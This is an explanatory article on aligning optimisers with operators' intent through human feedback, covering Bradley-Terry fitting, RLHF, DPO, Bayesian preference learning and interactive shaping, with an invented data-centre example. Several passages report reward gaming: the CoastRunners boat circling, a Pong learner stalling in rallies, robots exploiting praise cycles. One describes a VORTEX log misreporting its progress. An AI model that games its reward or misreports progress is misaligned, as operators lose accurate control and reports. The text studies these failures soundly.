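# Using operators' feedback to align an optimiser with what they intend, and where this fails

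## What is the case for aligning an optimiser through operators' feedback?

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for the action, setting or behaviour that scores highest on an objective, which is the rule that assigns the scores. Route planners, factory controllers and the programs that train chatbots are all optimisers. Whoever builds one has to supply the objective, but people can rarely write down everything they want. Aligning an optimiser through operators' feedback is one proposed remedy, in which the people who run the system judge what it does and the system learns its objective from their judgments.

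In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who uses a machine they cannot effectively interrupt must first make certain that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes this warning and gives a modern example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained a program to maximise its score, and it learned to score highly by going in circles without ever finishing the race, because the score was a poor proxy for racing.

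*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the predominant way of aligning large language models. In this method, a system learns by trial and error, using rewards from a model of human judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a scenario that applies the method to assistants for network operations. The example below is also set in network operations.

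### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a data-centre network with several thousand links. An optimiser monitors alarms from faulty links and proposes which links to take out of service for repair. Its designers gave it one objective, repair speed, so its score rises as the time between the alarm and the finished repair falls. Later sections return to this invented example.

The operators, who run the network and are answerable for what it does, want fast repairs too. But they also want enough spare capacity to absorb a second failure, and they want risky work to wait for the maintenance window, the hours after midnight when customers expect interruptions. They do not want a hurried fix to cause an outage two days later. The score includes none of these other goals, so on a Tuesday afternoon, with a neighbouring link already down, the optimiser proposes to pull link 12 at once because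 that scores best.

Repair speed is the proxy objective here, the scoring that the optimiser actually pursues. The true objective would be a scoring that exactly matched what the operators want. Nobody can observe the true objective directly, but the company can observe labels. A label is a recorded human judgment of an outcome: an approval, a rating, a choice between two plans, or an override, in which an operator rejects or replaces the action the system proposed. The hope is that enough labels will yield a better proxy than repair speed.

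Real networks have the same problem. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds*, simulated simplified versions of incidents at a large cloud provider. The provider's rule was to disable any link that lost roughly one packet in a million or more, as long as half of the switch's upward links were healthy. Disabling a link that lost about one packet in 100,000 congested the remaining links, and the speed that 99% of connections exceeded was 3.6 megabits per second, compared with 14.2 when the link was left on. The rule may be right for a link that loses one packet in a hundred. If a fibre cut then hit a second link, it was better to switch the mildly faulty one back on. The right action depended on the traffic, the severity of the fault and what else had broken, and the provider's fixed threshold was based on almost none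 of this.

### Four things that pass for what the operator wants

It is easy to talk about "what the operator wants" and mean any of four different things.

| Layer | In the invented network |
|---|---|
| The written objective | Minimise the minutes from alarm to finished repair |
| The label | At 14:10 on Tuesday an operator clicks "approve" on pulling link 12 |
| What the operator wanted at that moment | Link 12 repaired, with enough capacity left for the evening's traffic |
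| What the operator would endorse once the consequences were known | Link 12 left running until the maintenance window, because another link was about to fail at 18:00 |

Any two of these can differ. The operator may have clicked "approve" with thirty proposals waiting and the capacity chart on another screen, so the label reflects haste as much as judgment. Or the click may match exactly what the operator wanted, but they wanted it because they were wrong about how much capacity was left. A label given at 14:10 cannot reflect facts the operator did not know then, but one given on Wednesday morning might, which is one reason the timing of feedback matters.

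These layers loosely follow Gabriel's distinctions between aligning a system with a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what their behaviour shows they prefer) and informed preferences (what they would want if they were rational and had the facts). Gabriel also lists well-being and moral values, which become relevant once a system affects people other than its operator, such as the network's customers. Researchers often treat these as the same thing, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) both complain. The 2026 paper gives the example of the popular goal of making AI "helpful, honest, and harmless", in which helpfulness seems to be a matter of preference, harmlessness a matter of norms, and honesty something in between.

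The term "operational intent" is no more settled. In the FAA's *xTM Lexicon* (2022), a glossary for the US aviation regulator, it means an aircraft's planned position in space and time, which operators exchange to keep their vehicles apart. In *Intent-based System Design and Operation* (2025), it is something a user gives an automated system, and it includes the service levels the system must meet. Network engineers usually just say "intent". *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines that as a set of operational goals and outcomes that people declare without specifying how to reach them, and notes that other definitions exist. *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, uses the word for an instruction that an operator types in plain language, such as one beginning "Tonight is a major product launch", which a language model then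 turns into settings. On 40 instructions held back for testing, the better of two models got every setting right 94.2% of the time.

These network and system definitions cover only wants that somebody has stated. A test like the last one can show that a model translates the operator's sentence faithfully, but it can't show anything about conditions the operator left out. In what follows, operational intent means what operators want the system to achieve in the live situation, including the conditions they have not stated. It covers only what they want at the time, so a system can serve it perfectly on Tuesday afternoon and still do something they regret by Tuesday night.

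An optimiser works on a stand-in for what a person wants. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026) surveys image generators, but its description of how designers build this stand-in also applies to data centres. The person expresses what they want, and the designers turn that expression into something a machine can read, build a score from it, and weigh that score against other scores. Each stage can lose something. Yan and Cheng call the resulting mismatch the Human-Proxy Gap and distinguish it from prediction error. In the network example, a model could predict every "approve" and "reject" correctly and still miss what the operators wanted, if the screen on which they clicked never showed spare capacity.

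### Three forms of feedback

Explicit labelling means asking people to judge outcomes, often by saying which of two they prefer. In *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (Cercola, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2025), a person tuned a vehicle's suspension by comparing settings in pairs. An algorithm combined the answers with sensor measurements to choose what to try next, so nobody had to write a formula for a good ride. The network operators could similarly go through last month's faults at a desk and pick the better of two repair plans for each. Engineers can then use the answers to fit a reward model, a function that scores new outcomes in the operators' place.

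Real-time preference shaping changes a system's behaviour using feedback that people give while it is running. *Human-in-the-loop* (Wang, Xu and Jones, 2025) presents a controller for systems such as buildings and autonomous vehicles. The controller adds a small random variation to its own settings, a person says whether the present time step is better or worse than the one before, and the controller adjusts its settings in the direction the answer favours. The system is still reacting to the last change when the person judges it, so a controller that follows such judgments could make the whole system oscillate. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, theirs settles on the best point without oscillating, and they check the result in numerical experiments. In the invented network, an operator could watch traffic move off link 12 and signal "better" or "worse" as it goes.

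In continual adaptation, a deployed system keeps learning over weeks and months from the feedback its operators give as they work. For example, the design for data-centre networks in *NPO* (Gaikwad and Doke, 2025) learns from operators' likes and overrides. If the operators of the invented network keep overriding afternoon removals, the optimiser should come to propose fewer of them. One click can both stop the removal of link 12 now and add to the record from which the system learns.

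### From a choice to a number

A click is not yet a score. To get from one to the other a learner needs a preference model, an assumption about how people's wants produce their labels. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It gives each outcome a utility, a single number for how much the person wants it, and says that the chance of preferring A to B is

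P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

where uA and uB are the two utilities. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every utility changes nothing. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

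Learners use the formula in reverse, finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. If operators pick "wait for the window" over "pull it now" in 73 of 100 similar cases, the estimated utility of waiting is about 1 unit higher.

That inference rests on several assumptions. Every outcome must have a single number, which rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), a restriction that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) spells out. Mistakes must also become vanishingly rare as the gap between the numbers widens. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this was true of real people, so they built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The formula also does not distinguish one operator who wavers from a hundred firm operators who split 73 to 27. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the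 model a useful approximation that often works well, and its users need to claim little more than that.

### The argument in five steps

We can now state the case for the method in five steps. Christiano and colleagues made most of it, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) then stated two of its assumptions explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

1. Operators know more about what they want than they can write down.
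2. They can judge outcomes that they could not have specified.
3. A model can fit their judgments.
4. An optimiser that pursues the fitted model does what they want.
5. Further feedback corrects the errors that are left.

**Operators know more than they can write.** Christiano and colleagues give the example of rewarding a robot for scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would write that function. Gaikwad and Doke give a case closer to the invented network, in which a policy allows the removal of links below some bandwidth threshold, but operators keep refusing such removals in off-peak hours for reasons that nobody put in the policy. The case for learning from these refusals assumes that operators want something definite when they refuse, and that whatever the best available written objective leaves out is worth having.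 The second assumption is less obvious than it looks, because the usual alternative is to write a better objective, and each improvement leaves less for feedback to add. Namyar and colleagues wrote a better objective for choosing among the stopgaps that operators use while a repair is pending, such as disabling a link, rerouting traffic or doing nothing. They ranked these by estimated effect on connections across the whole data centre, and in some cases beat existing methods by a factor of more than 700.

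**Operators can judge what they could not specify.** Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of feedback from people who only compared short video clips. It was unclear how to write a reward for a backflip by hand. Leike and colleagues assume more generally that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They grant exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be no easier than giving it. Relying on feedback also assumes that people can see what matters when they judge. They can with a backflip, which lasts a couple of seconds and happens entirely on screen, but the effects of pulling link 12 may take two days to arrive.

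**A model can fit the judgments.** Leike and colleagues assume that a machine can learn users' intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They argue that most humans learn what others intend, and that machine learning can already handle fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. For this to work, the preference model has to be roughly right about how wants turn into labels, and the labels have to cover the situations that will come up. The labels also have to agree with each other well enough to indicate a consistent preference, but a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that most major papers on the method do not report how often their labellers agreed. Leike and colleagues also set aside the question of whose preferences should count and consider one system with one user, whereas a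 network has several operators working in shifts.

**Pursuing the model serves the operators.** Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable target exists in principle, because if any behaviour avoids the failures they list, there is also a reward function whose best policies (rules for choosing what to do) produce only such behaviour. This step assumes that the fitted model is that function or close enough to it. Gabriel warns that close may not be enough, since a proxy can be almost right and still have a disastrous optimum. The model must also score outcomes accurately when they are unlike any the operators labelled, because an optimiser seeks the highest-scoring outcomes, whatever they are. If the model fails to do so, the result is over-optimisation, in which the system pursues the proxy so far that the true objective gets worse.

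**Further feedback corrects the rest.** Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved performance and kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This makes it acceptable for the other steps to be imperfect, since a model that is somewhat wrong does little harm if someone soon corrects it. It assumes that operators notice errors before they become too hard to undo, and that the system does not shift the operators' standards in the meantime. If an operator overrides the removal of link 12, the system learns something about the next such proposal, but it learns nothing from an outage on Thursday unless somebody traces the outage back to link 12. The corrections come from the same people looking at the same screens, so if they could not see the problem when they gave the first label, more labels of the same kind will not reveal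 it.

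## How do explicit labels become an objective?

Engineers turn the network operators' picks between repair plans into an objective in five steps. They choose which pairs of plans to show, collect the operators' answers, fit utilities to those answers, run the optimiser on the fitted utilities, and use what they have learned to choose the next pairs.

Engineers ask people for comparisons because they are easier to give than scores. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of methods for tuning machines by trial, rating a run on a numerical scale is probably a lot harder for people than saying which of two runs was better. Christiano and colleagues found people's comparisons more consistent than their scores. In their simulated robotics tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from scores, even when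 a program supplied the exact scores. In Atari video games, neither method worked consistently better than the other.

### Fitting utilities to the picks

Say plan A waits for the maintenance window, plan B pulls the link at once, and the operators prefer A in 80 of 100 comparisons. For any utility difference we care to try, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance of each pick. Multiplying those chances together gives the likelihood, the probability of getting exactly these hundred picks. Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the difference with the highest likelihood, which is the one at which the model predicts the 80% that the operators actually produced:

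uA − uB = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

Programs usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which is about −50 at a difference of 1.39. It falls to −69 at a difference of zero (indifference) and to −65 at a difference of 3 (a near-certain preference for A), so the picks are evidence against both.

The estimate would be the same if operators had preferred A in 8 of 10 comparisons, but it would be much less certain. With 100 comparisons, the usual 95% range for the difference runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. With 10, it runs from slightly below zero to 2.9, so the operators might even prefer B. If they chose A every time, the best-fitting difference would be infinite unless the fit were constrained. Christiano and colleagues penalised extreme fits. They also assumed that 10% of answers are random, which raises the difference implied by 80 picks out of 100 from 1.39 to 1.61, so the same choices can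 give different utilities depending on what the engineers assume about the operators.

One number per plan is no help with a plan that nobody has seen. Engineers therefore fit a reward model, which takes a description of the plan (the hour, the severity of the fault, the spare capacity left) and returns a utility. They adjust it to make this quantity as small as possible over all the recorded picks:

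loss = average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The fit is maximum likelihood, as before, but a label on one pair now also affects the scores of similar plans. The model can only use what is in a plan's description, so if the description leaves out spare capacity, no number of labels will make the objective depend on it directly.

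### Few costly trials

Preferential Bayesian optimisation suits cases where each trial takes an hour of machine time and a person can judge a few dozen at most. It keeps a probability distribution over many utility functions instead of settling on the one that fits best. This distribution is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings have similar utilities. At first, almost any smooth utility function is plausible, and each comparison makes some more probable and others less. The program then picks the question whose answer should be most useful, typically one involving settings that might be very good but whose utility is still uncertain.

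The computing time for this bookkeeping grows with the cube of the number of answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tested the standard method on a common mathematical test function, with a program answering in place of a person. With two settings to tune, the method got through about 850 questions in ten hours. With ten settings it ran out of memory after 650, and with fifty it was infeasible. The paper's alternative uses a neural network as the reward model and estimates uncertainty only in the network's last layer. It completed all 4,000 questions in the ten-setting test. Few operators would answer even 650 questions about slow trials, so the number of settings will usually become a problem before the number of answers does.

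Most of these methods also take for granted that making the things to compare costs nothing and that people can always tell them apart. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, drop both assumptions. Their program makes one new sample per question and asks the operator to compare it with the previous one, where standard methods often make two. The operator may also answer "the same". The model supposes that the operator perceives the true difference in utility, Δ, blurred by random noise, and calls the new sample better only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold γ, the just-noticeable difference:

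P(new sample judged better) = Φ((Δ − γ) / (√2 σ))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and σ here is the size of the noise in judging one sample. The program learns γ along with the utilities. It then chooses the next sample whose comparison should reveal the most about the highest achievable utility. This steers it away from differences too small to notice and from comparisons whose outcome is too obvious to be informative.

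The method was tested with simulated answers on seven test functions. When 10% to 34% of random pairs were too close to call, its final recommendations were on average closer to the true optimum than any rival's. When every comparison had a definite answer, an existing method did better.

Erarslan and colleagues then tried it on a real laboratory extruder, which turns pea and hemp protein into a meat substitute. Three operators with different levels of experience each tuned the temperature, the water feed and the screw speed. A change takes five to ten minutes to show up in the product, and the samples have to be judged while warm. Each operator went through 30 steps. The first 15 used preset settings, with samples that a fourth operator had made and frozen beforehand. The program chose the settings for the other 15. The operators judged overall quality, considering fibre length, toughness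 and tearing force, and each answered "the same" two to four times.

The program recommended a different setting to each of the three operators, and all were satisfied. Each then tried between one and four times to improve on the recommendation by hand, and none preferred the result. This is decent evidence that a few dozen comparisons can produce a setting an operator accepts, but weaker evidence that the program does better than an operator working alone, because the researchers gauged satisfaction in informal interviews and ran no controlled comparison.

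The three settings may reflect three different tastes, or there may be several settings that anyone would accept. One operator did find two quite different settings acceptable. Either way, each fitted utility is specific to the person who gave the comparisons, and disagreement among operators is a source of error. The extruder is an easy case for the method because the operator is holding the product ten minutes after changing the settings.

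### Many cheap trials

A simulated robot can practise for thousands of hours, which is more than people can judge. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the learner's interactions and trained the learner using the reward model's scores.

Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to answer. With 700 answers per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 answers per game on seven Atari games, it did as well as or better than training on the true score in some games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In one robotics task, training on human answers worked better than training on answers computed from the true reward, apparently because the researchers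 had told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which was a useful hint.

They also tested giving all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. Labelling errors did not cause this, because a program gave the labels in line with the game's true score. But the labels covered only the learner's clumsy early play. As it improved, it reached situations they did not cover, and there the reward model captured only part of what mattered. The network operators would run the same risk if they labelled only last month's plans, because an optimiser trained on those labels will start to propose different ones.

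Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used to train a first version, and then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent, and the reward model overfitted until the researchers kept all the pairs from one ranking together during training. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

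Most of the rankings covered answers from the version that existed before reinforcement learning, so a milder form of the Pong problem was possible. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against it with a penalty for drifting away from that earlier version, whose answers the reward model knew best. Leaving aside some refinements, the system maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

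where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how much drifting costs. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

These labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers also split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the picks of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. So a reward model predicted a labeller's pick nearly as well as another labeller's pick would have. This is good evidence that a model can fit people's judgments, at least on answers like those it was trained on.

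In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, labellers agreed with each other at a similar rate, 72%. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. Taking the majority of three labels raised the labellers' agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%. This suggests that, for the network, an hour of operators explaining their picks to each other could help more than having each case labelled three times.

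Agreement does not show that labels are right. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers chose the same answer out of four as their hired labellers only 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries, compared with 25% by chance. They warned that evaluating a model with the same people who trained it shows that it fits their judgments, not that those judgments "capture what we really care about". InstructGPT's labellers were not its users, so they had to guess what each user wanted from a written prompt. Their instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when producing training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

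### Training without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective with the drift penalty has a known best solution. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is

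π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting policy and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the best policy takes the starting policy and makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward.

In the network example, β controls how strongly the policy favours the plan that operators prefer. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to choose plan A or plan B, and the fitted difference is 1.39. With β = 1, the best policy chooses A four times as often as B, which matches the operators' own split of 80 to 20. With the same labels and β = 0.1, it chooses A about a million times as often as B.

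Z(x) is too expensive to compute, but Rafailov and colleagues do not need it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x), which is the same for both answers to a prompt, cancels out. The formula for the probability of each human pick then contains only the policy and its starting point. Engineers can therefore fit the policy directly to the picks by maximum likelihood, just as they would have fitted the reward model. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

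Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the shortcut does not restrict which preferences the system can learn, because any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in this form. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, their method did at least as well as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

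However, the assumptions about people are the same as before, and the standard recipe learns from a fixed batch of comparisons, which is how the Pong learner went wrong. Engineers also have no separate scorer to inspect. They can still calculate the reward implied by the policy, but it comes from the same network whose behaviour they want to check.

### Bounds and sentences

A comparison carries very little information. An operator who rejects a plan because it leaves too little spare capacity can only click on the other plan, and the learner has to infer the reason.

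*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets people state targets and limits directly. A soft bound is a value the person would like to reach, and a hard bound is one that a solution must not cross. The main example is planning internal radiation treatment for cervical cancer, where a clinician might want more than 95% of the tumour covered and insist that the bladder receive a radiation dose below 601 centigrays. In the network, an operator might set a soft bound of repair within two hours and a hard bound of 30% spare capacity.

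In each round, the program shows a few options and the person moves one bound. The program treats the new value as a noisy reading of the bound the person has in mind. It also takes the move as a sign of interest in the options closest to the new bound, and updates its estimate of how the person weighs the objectives. Since the program treats even a hard bound as uncertain, a company that needs a limit to hold should enforce it separately.

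The guarantee covers only which options the program shows, not how well the person chooses among them. If the program may show slightly more than k options, its selection will do at least as well under the least favourable set of weights as the best possible k from the candidates it has already found. Chen and colleagues studied the person's choice experimentally, using simulated users and 21 online workers, who balanced realism against vivid colour in magazine covers. By the second round, the workers had found better options with bounds than with pairwise comparisons. They trusted bounds more but rated them as more mentally demanding, at 3.75 out of 5 against 2.75.

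The researchers then gave one expert half an hour on each of three past cancer cases. On a scale where the plan the clinic had approved scores 1, the expert's plans averaged 1.11 with bounds and 0.80 with pairwise comparisons. The gap is large, but with only one expert it is hard to know how far it would hold for others.

Operators could also say what they want. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) consider an organisation that already has a solver with a carefully built objective, such as a health programme deciding which mothers to call. A manager writes a preference in plain language, and a language model turns it into small bonuses and penalties for particular groups. The system adds these to the existing reward without changing the solver. After each run, it compares the results with those of the previous run, describes the change in words, and adds the description to the language model's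 instructions for the next attempt.

Xiong and Tambe prove that this loop converges to a Pareto-optimal result, where no change could improve either the original objective or the fit to the preference without worsening the other. The proof assumes that the solver always finds the best policy, that the measure of how far the results miss the preference is well behaved, and that the written feedback points, on average, roughly in the direction of improvement. The proof depends most on the last assumption, and one of their printed logs gives reason to doubt it. The program reported that it had reached its target of 50% coverage for older mothers, and in the next line recommended raising their bonus to reach 50%.

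Pareto optimality also guarantees an operator little, because a solution can be Pareto-optimal while ignoring the preference entirely or sacrificing nearly everything else to it. The tests used a simulated population of 800 mothers and preferences written by the researchers, and no real manager took part. When the preference favoured mothers on low incomes, their share of the calls rose from 22% to 75%. The researchers' example of such a preference begins "Slightly prefer", and a manager who had written that might not have wanted the share to more than triple.

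### Choosing the next question

The last step of the loop, deciding what to ask next, is hard to do well. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Models can disagree about a pair because it is informative, but also because it is odd and unlike the cases that matter.

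When there are several objectives, the program can select which objective to query as well as which pair of answers. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models with two to five objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair and each objective, the program estimates which answer the labeller would prefer and compares this with the policy's current preference. It selects questions where the two differ most and where it has not already used many similar questions about the same objective. In the network, it would select the question of which plan is better for spare capacity, rather than whether pulling link 12 is faster, because the policy's preference on speed already matches the estimate.

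In the experiments, existing reward models supplied all 1,800 labels for each method, so the results show how well the program learns from consistent machine labels rather than from people. The program's average reward was the highest in all nine combinations of model and dataset. With two objectives the lead was sometimes large (10.72 against 9.37 for the best alternative on one model), but with four or five it was often within the variation between repeated evaluations. On the two-objective dataset, choosing questions at random worked better than both older methods of choosing them on all three models.

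Vu and colleagues prove that their way of choosing questions achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage, meaning the range of different changes to the policy that the questions can inform. The proof does not extend to how well the trained model behaves. Their most useful finding for operators may be that discarding pairs on which the objectives conflict, as some earlier methods do to reduce noise, lowered the average reward in all nine combinations. A plan that repairs link 12 quickly but uses up the spare capacity presents such a conflict, so the operators should see it.

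## How can feedback steer a system while it runs?

Giving feedback while a network runs is harder than comparing last month's repair plans at a desk, where an operator can take a minute over each pair. An operator who presses "better" or "worse" while watching traffic move off link 12 is reacting to something that happened a moment earlier. The network is still rerouting traffic, so the state on the screen will not last, and the operator can compare it only with what they remember of the last few moments. Each request for feedback also takes their attention away from running the network.

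The delay between an action and its feedback can be enough to mislead a learner. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts this delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds takes between 6 and 24 more actions in that time. Engineers can credit the feedback to an earlier action, but the right delay to assume depends on the trainer and the task. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while just over a second worked in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019).

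### A controller that follows "better" and "worse"

The controller from Wang and colleagues, which allows for a system that has not settled, repeats four operations at every time step.

1. Take the current settings, u, and add a small random change. Its size is δ, and its direction, v, is drawn afresh each time.
2. Apply the altered settings. The plant, which is the engineers' word for the system under control, moves to a new state.
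3. Ask the person whether the new state is better than the last one, and record the answer, b, as +1 for yes and −1 for no.
4. Move the settings along the random change if the answer was yes, and against it if the answer was no.

The fourth operation is the update rule, in which η sets how far each answer moves the settings:

u(next) = u + (η / 2δ) × b × v

For example, a thermostat might start at 20.0 degrees, with δ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, so that each answer moves the setting by 0.1. The first random change is upward, so the controller tries 20.5. The occupant says "better", and the setting rises to 20.1. The next random change is downward, so the controller tries 19.6. The occupant says "worse", and the setting rises to 20.2. A single answer can be misleading, because the comparison also depends on the previous random change and on the heat still spreading through the room. But over many steps,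 the answers tend to move the setting towards what the occupant prefers.

The proof that this works rests on three main assumptions:

- The plant is stable. At any fixed settings it approaches a single resting state exponentially fast, and a small change in the settings moves that resting state only a little.
- The person's utility does not change. It has one peak and falls away on all sides at least as fast as some parabola. (Wang and colleagues write it as a cost to minimise and call it strongly convex.)
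- The person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Wang and colleagues prove that the plant stays, on average, within a bounded distance of the resting state for its current settings. This bound holds even if the person's answers are wrong, because one answer can move the settings by only η/2δ. It rules out wild swings, but consistently bad answers could still gradually move the settings to bad values.

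If the answers do follow the assumptions, the settings also approach the best ones, u\*. For any step k and any earlier step j,

average of ‖u_k − u\*‖² ≤ (1 − mη/4)^(k−j) × average of ‖u_j − u\*‖² + remainder

where m measures how sharply the utility falls away from its peak. The first term shrinks towards zero as the answers accumulate. The remainder does not, and it is larger when the random changes are larger or the plant is slower, so the controller ends up near the best settings and keeps moving around them.

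The bound is also useful only if the plant settles quickly, with its squared distance from rest falling by more than half at every time step. An engineer with a slow plant can meet this condition by waiting longer between questions. Neither plant in the first simulation meets it, because a disturbance can grow for one step before it dies away, but the controller worked on both. In the long run it was about as accurate as an idealised version in which the person judges the settled state directly. On the slower plant it overshot further and varied more from run to run.

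With the step sizes in that simulation, a controller that started from zero would need answers to more than 750 questions to reach the best settings for the slower plant, even if every answer moved it straight towards those settings.

The second simulation modelled the heating of a building, using 13 state variables. A program stood in for the occupant. It used a standard formula to predict what percentage of people typing in sweatpants and a T-shirt would be dissatisfied at each temperature, and turned the predictions into "better" and "worse". After careful tuning of η and δ, the temperature reached the optimum without overshooting much. This is mildly encouraging, because the comfort formula does not have the shape that the proof requires. But the simulation did not include an occupant getting bored with the questions, or changing clothes, which would have changed the utility.

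### Praise as a reward

People often find it more natural to press "good" or "bad" than to compare each moment with the one before. The simplest way to use these presses is to add them to the score the system already maximises, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching its charging dock, three steps away, and a trainer adds 1 point whenever it moves a step nearer. Each step of delay reduces the value of a point by 1%. Going straight to the dock is worth about 12.8 points. Repeatedly moving one step nearer and one step back is worth about 50 if the robot does it for ever, so it learns to do that instead. MacGlashan and colleagues report that earlier researchers often ran into such "positive reward cycles" when they treated human feedback as a reward.

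Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the dock. For each move from s to a new state s′, the robot then receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 here. A step back now costs about as much as a step nearer earns. Over a whole run, every potential cancels except that of the starting state, which the robot cannot change. In the example this adds 3 points to every route. Going straight to the dock is still worth about 12.8, but circling is worth only 3.

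Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from a simple rescaling, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A human trainer is unlikely to satisfy the condition by instinct, since they would have to criticise each backward step by just the right amount.

The guarantee is also a drawback when the operators' written objective is wrong. If the network's score counts only repair speed, feedback that meets the condition can help the optimiser learn faster, but the best policy will still be to pull link 12 at once. Feedback that corrects the objective has to change the best policy, and then the theorem no longer rules out circling.

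### Praise as a comment on what the system just did

Knox and Stone's TAMER framework (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009) avoids the circle by not adding up future praise. It uses the trainer's presses to fit a model of how the trainer would rate each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The robot above would walk straight to its dock, because a step nearer always has the higher rating. The model stays the same when the trainer presses nothing, since the trainer may have stopped watching.

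TAMER optimises only for the next rating because it relies on the trainer to consider an action's long-term effects. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer does this before pressing the button. That seems reasonable for a robot approaching a dock, but an operator who presses "good" as traffic moves smoothly off link 12 has not yet seen the evening's load.

TAMER also works best if the trainer rates the same action in the same way throughout. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would raise their standards as the system improved, and MacGlashan and colleagues later found that ratings do depend on the trainer's expectations. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. Each worker was first told that their dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and watched it behave accordingly for two runs. On the third run, every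 dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Workers rated the first step of that run on a scale from −50 to 50, giving an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good.

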